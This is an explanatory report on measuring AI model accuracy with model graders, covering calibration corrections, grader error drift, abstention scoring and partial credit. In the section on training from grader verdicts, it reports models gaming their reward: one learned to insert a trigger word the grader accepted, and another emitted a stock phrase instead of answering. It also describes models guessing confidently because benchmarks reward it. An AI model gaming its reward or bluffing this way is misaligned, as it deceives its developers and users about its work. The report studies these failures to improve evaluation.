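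A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ, that controls how much the machine verdicts count:

estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (grader's pass rate on the rest − grader's pass rate on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the grader. The evaluator picks the λ that gives the lowest variance. This λ is close to 0 when the grader's verdicts carry little information.

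In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator. For pass-or-fail labels, PPI++ with the best λ reaches the lowest variance possible in their setting. The table applies their formulas to a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, assuming 200 human labels on randomly chosen outputs and unlimited machine verdicts.

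| Method | Width of interval, model right 50% of the time | Width of interval, model right 90% of the time | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 14 points | 8 points | The labelled outputs are a random sample |
| Rogan–Gladen | 18 points | 15 points | The grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on the labelled outputs as on the rest |
| Prediction-powered inference | 12 points | 9 points | The labelled outputs are a random sample |
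| PPI++ | 11 points | 7 points | The labelled outputs are a random sample |

For the stronger model, basic prediction-powered inference does slightly worse than the human labels alone. The grader misjudges 12% of that model's outputs, while the model is wrong on only 10%, so the grader adds more noise than it removes. PPI++ avoids this by giving the grader's verdicts less weight.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator is more useful than prediction-powered inference when the calibration set is not a random sample of the outputs under test. Suppose an evaluator calibrates this grader on old outputs, 75% of which are correct. At that accuracy the false accepts and false rejects cancel, so the evaluator measures no overshoot. The grader then gives a score of 60% to a new model that is right half the time, and prediction-powered inference leaves that score unchanged. The Rogan–Gladen estimator corrects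 it to 50%, because it depends on the grader's error rates, not on the share of correct outputs in the calibration set.

Evaluators may be tempted to measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them for every new model, whereas prediction-powered inference needs new human labels for each one.

### How many labels a grader saves

With unlimited machine verdicts, the benefit of PPI++ depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human labels:

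equivalent number of labels = actual labels / (1 − ρ²)

In the table, ρ² is about 0.38 for the model that is right half the time, so 200 human labels combined with the grader's verdicts give an estimate as precise as 320 human labels alone. For the stronger model, ρ² is about 0.24, and the same 200 labels are equivalent to roughly 260. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests that a grader is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. Arawjo's software also reports no statistics for fewer than 15 human labels, partly because prediction-powered inference performs poorly with very few.

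Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In practice, they found even smaller reductions. This limit matters most for the newest models, since evaluators may have no stronger model to grade them with. It need not apply to a grader with a correct answer key, because such a grader can be far more accurate than the model.

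The Rogan–Gladen estimator can require more human labels than estimating accuracy from human labels alone. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% before the correction can beat human labels alone for even one model. At 90%, it does so only for models that are right between about 17% and 83% of the time. None of the seven graders they assessed using Chatbot Arena met the formula's condition, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

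In a larger test by Choi and colleagues, eight models graded one another's multiple-choice answers without seeing the answer key. The correction saved labels in only 6 of 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and in none of the 56 pairs on MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images. The comparison favoured the graders because it assumed the best possible split of calibration items and ignored the effort of finding them. In the best pair, GPT-5.5 graded answers from the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and labelling outputs directly would have taken 1.45 times as many labels as using the correction.

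Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many labels as direct labelling. GPT-5.5 was right on about 81% of the questions, so a grader that marked every answer correct would have been almost as accurate as Claude Sonnet 5. These results are stronger evidence against the Rogan–Gladen estimator than against correction in general, because PPI++ can give weak verdicts a low weight.

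### When the grader treats two models differently

Reusing one set of error rates across models is safe only if the grader errs at the same rates on every model's outputs. Suppose model A is right 50% of the time and model B 55%. The grader passes 90% of correct outputs from both, but it rejects 70% of A's incorrect outputs and 90% of B's.

| | Model A | Model B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 50% | 55% | +5 points |
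| Reported score | 60% | 54% | −6 points |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 50% | 40% | −10 points |
| Corrected with B's error rates | 62.5% | 55% | −7.5 points |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 50% | 55% | +5 points |

The raw scores put the worse model first, and shared calibration makes the mistake bigger. When both models get the same correction, the specificity terms cancel in the difference, leaving

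corrected gap = reported gap / J

For any grader better than chance, J is between 0 and 1. Shared calibration can therefore widen the gap between two scores but cannot change which is higher, so it cannot correct a reversed ranking.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered them. A third model, Mistral Large, read each answer's reasoning with the final letter removed and judged whether it led to the correct option. According to the answer key, Gemma was right on 76.6% of the test questions and Qwen on 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 points.

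Fiedler set aside a third of the questions for calibration and used only Qwen's answers to them for the shared calibration. This imitates the situation of an evaluator who has labels for an existing model but not for the new model being compared with it.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
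| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | +14.2 points | +9.0 to +19.5 |

The estimate of −33 is the raw gap of −12.7 divided by Qwen's J of 0.38. Its interval excludes every positive value, including the true difference, so a reader would have confidently concluded that the worse model was better.

The grader, Mistral Large, differed more in sensitivity than in specificity between the two models, although Fiedler's discussion stresses its low specificity on Gemma's answers. It accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Its J for Gemma was 0.09, which made it close to useless for grading that model. Giving each model its own Rogan–Gladen correction removed the confident error but widened the interval so much that it ruled out almost nothing. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead, perhaps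 because the labelled third of the questions happened to favour Gemma.

Arawjo's simulations show that close agreement between a grader and people is poor protection against false findings, though researchers often cite it to justify using raw scores. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a consistent grader adds little random noise, so even a slight bias towards one model can look statistically significant. High agreement, as measured by Cohen's kappa, did not remove the risk for pass-or-fail verdicts either.

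### What to check before trusting a comparison

Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's sensitivity, specificity and J separately for each model, with intervals. If J is low, any corrected score will be unstable. Evaluators comparing two models should also report the difference between the models' J values. If the interval for that difference excludes 0, the models should not share a calibration. In the biology test, the difference was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13, so this check would have detected the problem.

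Comparing J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) across models doesn't catch every problem, because differences in sensitivity and specificity can offset each other. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on one model's outputs, and 0.7 and 0.9 on another's. J is 0.6 for both. If each model is right half the time, the grader scores them at 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 points between equally accurate models. Correcting both scores with the same pooled sensitivity and specificity widens that gap to about 33 points.

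Fiedler's engineering questions come close to this. As a grader, Mistral Large had clearly lower specificity for Gemma than for Qwen (0.64 against 0.80) and slightly higher sensitivity (0.71 against 0.65). The interval for the difference in J included 0, but shared calibration gave Gemma a lead of 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as comparing J.

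Even small differences matter when two models are nearly equal. If an evaluator corrects model B's score with model A's error rates, the resulting error is

error in B's accuracy = [θ_B × (sensitivity for B − sensitivity for A) − (1 − θ_B) × (specificity for B − specificity for A)] / J_A

For the models in the first table of scores, this gives −0.45 × 0.2 / 0.6, or −15 points, which is why B's accuracy fell from 55% to 40%. On the MMLU-Pro maths questions, the true difference between Gemma and Qwen was 0.3 points and the interval for the difference in J included 0. Shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. An interval for the difference in J may include 0 only because the calibration set was too small to reveal the difference.

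In a reporting checklist, Fiedler asks evaluators to state whether a score is raw or corrected, which method they used, how large the calibration set was, whether the models shared it, and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers. If the checks look bad, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than searching for the method that gives the most favourable result.

These checks require labels for every model, so they bring back some of the labeling work that shared calibration was meant to avoid. Once a grader's error rates have proved stable across a group of models, evaluators can reuse them with more confidence, although the rates may still differ for the next model.

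A grader's error rates can also vary within one model's outputs. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring them separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's score and then combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the grader's error rates into the estimate and has a version that lets them differ between groups. Each extra group needs its own calibration items, so the supply of these items limits how many groups evaluators can use.

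### Error rates drift as models change

Error rates measured on a calibration set may not hold for a newer model, because its outputs may differ from those in the set. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of model graders working without an answer key, in which specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model under test became stronger. Strong models tend to make mistakes that are harder to spot. The grader also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

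Correcting a score with outdated error rates can make it less accurate. Suppose an evaluator measured a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.68, and the specificity has since dropped to 0.17. A new model that is right 80% of the time scores 89%, and the outdated correction raises this to 98%. Gupta and Joshi found less evidence of such drift during training for graders that have an answer key, and they treat it as a hypothesis. But the maths checkers that Huang and colleagues tested rejected correct answers more often when they came from stronger models, so evaluators who use a key should also recheck their grader's error rates.

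Training a model on a grader's verdicts can change the grader's error rates much faster. Developers often train a model by rewarding each output that passes. On average, a correct output gets a reward equal to the sensitivity, and a wrong one gets 1 − specificity. The difference is J, so J determines how strongly training favours correct outputs. If errors are random, a J between 0 and 1 mostly slows learning. At 0 the model learns nothing useful, and below 0 it learns to produce wrong outputs.

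Some models can learn well even when many rewards are randomly wrong. In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions, and Qwen 2.5 7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% when every reward was right. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong. Random errors can also lower a model's final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

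Errors that a model can learn to trigger do far more harm. In another experiment, researchers made a grader accept any answer that contained a particular word. The trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean grader, because including the word earned the reward more reliably than solving the problem. Models have also exploited flaws that nobody planted. One learned to produce a stock opening phrase instead of an answer in 94% of its outputs.

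A false accept is much less dangerous when the model can't deliberately cause it. In one study, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by about 8 points without noticeably changing accuracy on separate tests. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs, although most of the evidence comes from small models and mathematical tasks.

Calibration before training can easily miss a trigger. If one wrong output in 1,000 contains it, a set of 200 items will probably include none, and the grader's specificity will look unaffected. After training, nearly every output may contain the trigger, and specificity on those outputs may be close to 0. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted measure of accuracy alongside the reward.

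### The labels set the limit

All these corrections move the score towards the rate at which people would pass the outputs, whether or not those people are right. Choi and colleagues extend the bias formula to human labels. If labellers pass 98% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, a model that is right 60% of the time gets a human pass rate of

0.98 × 0.6 + 0.30 × 0.4 ≈ 71%

Collecting more labels narrows the interval, but it stays around 71% rather than moving to 60%. If a more careful panel has measured the labellers' error rates, the evaluator can apply the correction a second time, though this adds more uncertainty. Without such a panel, one label per output is not enough to recover the true accuracy. When qualified experts disagree about what counts as correct, there may be no better panel to consult.

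The correction does not fix specification errors. If labellers applied τ-bench's written rule to the airline tasks, they would agree with the checker every time, so J would be 1 and the do-nothing agent's corrected score would still be 38%.

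## Confidence and abstention under binary scoring

Most benchmarks mark "I don't know" as incorrect and give it 0 points, so a model gains nothing by admitting that it is unsure. Correcting the score for the grader's errors doesn't change this, because the grader is following the rule correctly.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a probability q of being correct. Under binary scoring, the expected score for giving that answer is

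q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

and the score for abstaining is 0. Answering is therefore never worse than abstaining, and it is better whenever q is above 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a general version. If one of a finite list of possible answers must be right, at least one of them has some chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best choice. The result doesn't cover questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell, which a few benchmarks include on purpose.

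"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under binary scoring even a blind guess has a slightly higher expected score than "I don't know".

### How much of the argument is mathematics

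Kalai and colleagues use this result to help explain why language models still "hallucinate", or state plausible falsehoods with confidence. They trace the errors to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the data, which pretraining encourages.

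Later training could teach the model to abstain in these cases. According to Kalai and colleagues, it often fails to, because developers use benchmark scores to choose data, methods and models, and most benchmarks reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give that response 3 or 4 points out of 10, while an answer with factual errors can earn 5 or 6.

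This last step is a claim about how companies behave. The proofs show that an incentive exists, but they can't show how strongly developers respond to it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which updates the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
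|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Correct when told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 20.2% |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy in the ordinary test, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Its lead disappears when the prompt tells both models to make their best guess, so it came from guessing more often rather than from knowing more. But OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, so at least one developer has accepted lower accuracy on a benchmark in exchange for fewer errors. The incentive is real, but it is probably only one of several reasons that confident errors persist.

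### Putting a price on mistakes

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to announce a confidence threshold t in the prompt. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is then

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if q is greater than t, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering when its confidence is above t and abstaining otherwise. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2; the 2026 version has 3. A blind guess at a birthday with t = 0.75 loses almost 3 points on average. An evaluator can create the same incentive by giving "I don't know" a score of t and a wrong answer 0, which may be easier to explain.

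Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions. Model A answers everything and gets 400 right and 600 wrong. Model B gets 380 right and 120 wrong, and abstains on the other 500. Binary scoring puts A ahead, 40% to 38%. The table shows their total points under different thresholds.

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 400 | 380 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −200 | +260 |
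| 0.75 | 3 | −1,400 | +20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5,000 | −700 |

B scores higher than A at any threshold above 0.04. Only 20 of A's 500 extra answers (4%) were correct, so giving them helps only if the penalty for mistakes is very small. At a threshold of 0.9, B also scores lower than a model that never answers, because only 76% of B's answers are right. The scores in the table hold only if the models behave the same way at every threshold. If the prompt states the threshold, B should abstain more often at 0.9, and A should stop guessing.

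Kalai and colleagues tested whether this kind of scoring would encourage developers to reduce hallucinations. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it finds that its answers disagree. On the ordinary SimpleQA test, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered the accuracy of all four models, with Grok 4 falling from 49% to 36%. When the prompt stated the penalty, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty tested.

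Part of that result comes from the design, because with no penalty the safeguard picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. Deducting a point for each error made the safeguard worthwhile even when the prompt didn't mention the penalty. Stating the rule also lets a cautious model guess when the test rewards guessing. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt asked for its best guess.

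### Other ways to score uncertainty

The simplest alternative is a three-way verdict, used in SimpleQA, in which the grader marks each output correct, incorrect or not attempted. Readers can then apply their own penalty for wrong answers, provided they have at least two of the three shares. Accuracy on attempted questions is not enough by itself. GPT-5-mini beats o4-mini by 43% to 21% on that measure, but a model could reach 100% by answering one easy question and declining the rest.

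A penalised index combines the three shares into one number. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one for 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, equivalent to a confidence threshold of 0.5. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), the benchmarking company that runs the index, frontier models scored only slightly above 0 when it launched.

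By December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The new version drops questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. An easier test therefore does not explain the improvement since 2025.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Claude Fable 5.2's two scores imply that about 12% of its responses were wrong and 9% were partial answers or abstentions, for a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, at 8%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, so the rate is a poor guide to usefulness unless it is read alongside accuracy.

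Evaluators can also ask for a probability with each answer. A scoring rule for probabilities is "proper" if a model gets its best expected score by stating what it really believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability p and the result Z, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the expected value is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

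This is lowest when p equals q. A wrong answer stated with 90% confidence costs 0.81, and one stated with 50% confidence costs 0.25.

The Brier score alone doesn't reward knowledge, since a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence gets a perfect score. Kalai and colleagues make the same objection to using calibration error to measure hallucination. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

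One way to reward both knowledge and honesty is to give a point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier score. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, prove that this is closely related to threshold scoring. Multiply the threshold scores by 1 − t, so that a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. If the model answers whenever p is at least t, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

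pZ − p²/2 = ½ × [Z − (p − Z)²]

which is half the combined score. A stated probability therefore lets an evaluator test every threshold at once.

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes scoring all the probabilities that a model assigns to the options in a multiple-choice question, including "I don't know":

score = (probability on the correct answer − probability on wrong answers) × (1 − probability on "I don't know")

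Suppose two models each assign 40% probability to the correct answer. One assigns 59% to wrong answers and 1% to "I don't know", and scores −0.19. The other assigns 21% to wrong answers and 39% to "I don't know", and scores +0.12. Both have the same binary accuracy. Burns tested six models on 12 adapted benchmarks, and on half of the benchmarks every model's average score was negative.

However, this score is not proper and can reward overconfidence. On a question with two options, a model that is 60% sure of one has an expected score of 0.04 if it reports 60% and 40%. Reporting 100% for that option raises the expected score to 0.20. Burns designed the score to encourage trustworthy behaviour rather than calibrated probabilities, but a model trained to maximise it would learn to report 100% whenever it was more than 50% sure. The evaluator also needs access to the model's probabilities, which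 a written answer doesn't provide.

### Who sets the penalty

The right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym is less harmful than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. The penalty can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose a third model, C, gets 200 questions right and 10 wrong and abstains on 790. With a threshold of 0.5, it scores 190, below model B's 260. With a threshold of 0.75, it scores 170, above B's 20.

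Kalai and colleagues respond that an arbitrary penalty is fair if the prompt states it, and that a single model can be best at every stated threshold. It therefore makes sense to report results at several thresholds. They also acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so these tests may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

A stated penalty helps only if models act on it, and many do so poorly. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models kept answering even when the penalty for an error far outweighed the possible reward, and that their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) notes that applying the threshold to the stated confidence afterwards improved the first study's results. The models could therefore give useful estimates of their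 own accuracy without acting on them.

The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the penalty grew, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points and no safeguard, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

The wording of the prompt also affects how often a model abstains. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt written for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, 13 of which produced abstention rates above 80% at a threshold of 100%. A low score under a stated penalty may therefore mean that a model lacks knowledge, misjudges its own knowledge or responds badly to the prompt.

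Training can help a model adjust how often it abstains to the stated threshold. An earlier attempt to train one model for all thresholds failed, and He and colleagues explain why. The usual training method has a model answer each question several times, then rescales the rewards by how much they vary. If every attempt is either a wrong answer or an abstention, rescaling gives a wrong answer the same value whether the penalty was 1 point or 9. In their own training, He and colleagues removed the rescaling and limited the largest penalties. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

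That is still 9 points short of the 90% target. On a version of SimpleQA where the model could correctly answer only about 5% of the questions, its accuracy averaged 38 points below the requested level. The scoring rule rewards a model for recognizing which questions it is likely to get wrong, but it can't give the model that ability.

### The grader has to recognise an abstention

A three-way grader can make more kinds of mistakes than a binary one. "I'm not certain, but probably 1912" could count as an answer or an abstention. If a grader counts such replies as correct when the date is right and as abstentions when it is wrong, a model can avoid every penalty by hedging. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) removes the ambiguity by accepting only the exact reply "IDK" as an abstention, and counts empty or cut-off replies as errors. However, a model can then lose points if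 it declines to answer but doesn't use that exact reply.

Penalties also magnify grading errors. Marking a wrong answer correct raises the score by 1 point under binary scoring, by 4 points with a threshold of 0.75, and by 10 points with a threshold of 0.9. For a threshold of t, the increase is 1/(1 − t).

Grading errors can also change when answering scores better, on average, than abstaining. If a grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, an answer with a probability q of being correct passes with probability 0.3 + 0.6q. With a stated threshold of 0.5, answering has the higher expected score whenever q is above one third, so the grader encourages guesses that the rule was meant to prevent. With a threshold of 0.9, answering never has the higher expected score, even when the model is certain, because the grader rejects 10% of correct answers.

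Some evaluations test abstention separately. According to its Stanford AIMS Lab page, *AbstentionBench* uses 20 datasets to test whether models decline unanswerable or underspecified questions. It reports precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and recall, the share of such questions that the model declined. A model could do well on this test and still be overconfident about answerable questions.

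### How grading errors distort measured confidence

Evaluators check whether a model's confidence is justified by comparing it with verdicts, so errors in the verdicts can make good confidence estimates look bad. Suppose the same grader, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, scores answers from a perfectly calibrated model. Answers given with 50% confidence pass 60% of the time, and answers given with 95% confidence pass 87% of the time. The model therefore looks underconfident on the first group and overconfident on the second.

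This example assumes that, once correctness is known, the grader's errors are unrelated to the model's confidence. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that the distortion is worse when the two are related. The paper studies AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect measure of uncertainty and 0.5 for a useless one. Random grading errors pull it towards 0.5 without favouring any measure, but if the grader and an uncertainty measure share a bias, AUROC can rank a worse measure above a better one.

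Length is one such bias. Suppose the key is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, in its usual form scores this answer 0.29 because five of the six words are not in the key. A grader that requires 0.5 marks it wrong. One common uncertainty measure multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer. If each word has a probability of 0.95, the product is 0.95 for one word but 0.74 for six, so the longer answer is rated less certain. The evaluation then counts this lower certainty as correctly detecting an error, although the answer was right.

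Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty measures using seven types of grader, four models and four datasets. The ranking of the measures changed with the grader. Using answer length as the measure did about as well as serious methods under graders based on word overlap or similar techniques, but came last under model graders.

Four people labelled each of 450 answers to find out which graders to trust. Their agreement with one another had a kappa between 0.83 and 0.86. A prompted model grader reached 0.80 to 0.85 with the same people. ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.5, which several earlier studies had used, had a kappa of 0.

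Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend model graders for this purpose, once they have been checked against human labels. Their tests covered only questions with a single short answer, and model graders may share other biases with the confidence scores they help to evaluate. For example, if a confident tone makes a grader more likely to accept a wrong answer, a model that sounds confident and states high confidence will look better calibrated than it is.

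## What pass or fail leaves out: partial success, reasoning and quality

Even a correct verdict carries little information. Information theory measures it in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that could equally well go either way. If a share p of outputs pass, the average number of bits per verdict is

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail verdict carries an average of 1 bit of information when half the outputs pass and about 0.29 bits when 95% pass, because a reader could guess most of the verdicts in the second case. A mark from 0 to 7 can carry up to 3 bits. Some of the extra bits may be noise, since adding random points to the marks also raises the count.

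### Partial success

Mathematics olympiads mark each proof from 0 to 7. Suppose one model's six proofs earn 7, 7, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and another's earn 7, 7, 6, 6, 5 and 5. If only a 7 counts as a pass, both models pass two proofs, although the first has 14 of the 42 points and the second has 36. If a 6 also counts, the first model still passes two but the second passes four.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofBench, a dataset of such marks. Three 2025 models each wrote proofs for 145 competition problems, and experts marked the 435 results. Each problem had its own marking scheme. For one about the roots of a polynomial, the scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of three further steps, so a proof that stops after the first of those steps gets at most 3. For the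 41% of proofs that more than one expert marked, the marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

The researchers then looked for a model grader that could reproduce the experts' marks. OpenAI's o3 was off by 1.68 points on average when it was given only the problem and the proof, and by 0.96 when it also had a reference solution and the marking scheme. Taking the median of five such runs, a method they call ProofGrader, cut the error to 0.93 points. Without the extra material, o3 marked weak proofs (those the experts gave 0 to 2) an average of 1.7 points too high. A finer scale is therefore of limited use to a grader that has no marking scheme.

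Ma and colleagues tested whether the finer marks were useful by having o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Each grader picked the proof it rated highest, and the researchers compared the marks experts had given to the graders' picks.

| How the best of 16 proofs was chosen | Experts' average mark for the chosen proof |
|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail model grader | 2.48 |
| ProofGrader | 4.14 |
| The experts' own marks | 4.62 |

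A pass-or-fail grader can't choose between two proofs that both pass or both fail, which explains some of the gap. But ProofGrader also had a marking scheme and five runs, while the binary graders had no marking scheme, so the gap in the table is larger than the finer scale would produce by itself.

The experts gave a model's proof for a 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problem 6 out of 7, and so did the fine-grained grader. According to Ma and colleagues, the binary grader failed it because of one incorrect inequality and one false side claim. That verdict is defensible if "correct" means free of errors, but it is a poor measure of how close the model came.

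### When every step has to be right

Many tasks succeed only if every step in a long series goes right. If each step succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, a task with 50 steps succeeds with probability q⁵⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Tasks with all 50 steps right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

A model whose accuracy on each step rises steadily from 90% to 99% will seem to make almost no progress for a while and then improve suddenly.

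All-or-nothing scoring was central to a 2023 dispute over "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. Wei and colleagues had collected many examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule had produced many of the jumps. In multi-digit arithmetic, for example, an answer passed only if every digit was right. When the researchers gave credit for nearly correct answers, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size.

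Later work found this explanation incomplete. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) reported that on some tasks models stayed at chance level until their error at predicting text fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. A jump that comes from the scoring rule can also matter in practice, because someone who needs all 50 steps done correctly will rarely get that from the 90% model but often will from the 99% one.

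The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which real errors often aren't. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Vietnam's school-leaving exam, where some questions consist of four true-or-false statements. Qwen3.5-27B judged 92.6% of the statements correctly. If its errors had been independent, it would have got all four right on about 74% of the questions. It did so on 81.0%, because its mistakes tended to fall in the same questions.

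The exam's official marking is a compromise between all-or-nothing and proportional credit. It gives 0.10 points for one correct statement, 0.25 for two, 0.50 for three and 1 for four. The table compares the three rules on the same answers.

| Rule | Qwen3.5-27B's average per question | Average for tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| Official marking | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Proportional credit | 0.93 | 0.50 |

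Partial credit recognises incomplete knowledge, but it also rewards guessing. Even a seemingly minor choice of scoring rule can have a large effect on a comparison. On the 2025 history exam, the model would have ranked at the 90th percentile of the 481,293 candidates with proportional credit, but it ranked at the 77th under the official marking. The official ranking is the fair one because the human candidates got no proportional credit either.

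### Right answers with faulty reasoning

A checker that grades only the final answer can't detect errors in the reasoning behind it. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), people reviewed both the chosen option and the justification in models' answers to a multilingual version of MMLU. Matching the option against the key agreed with the reviewers' judgment of the option 98.1% of the time, but with their judgment of the whole response only 85.6% of the time, mainly because some responses gave the right option with a wrong justification.

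The reviewers accepted 37.9% of the responses overall. At the upper limit, where every disagreement was a right option with a bad justification, option matching would have passed about 52%, and more than a quarter of those passes would have had faulty reasoning.

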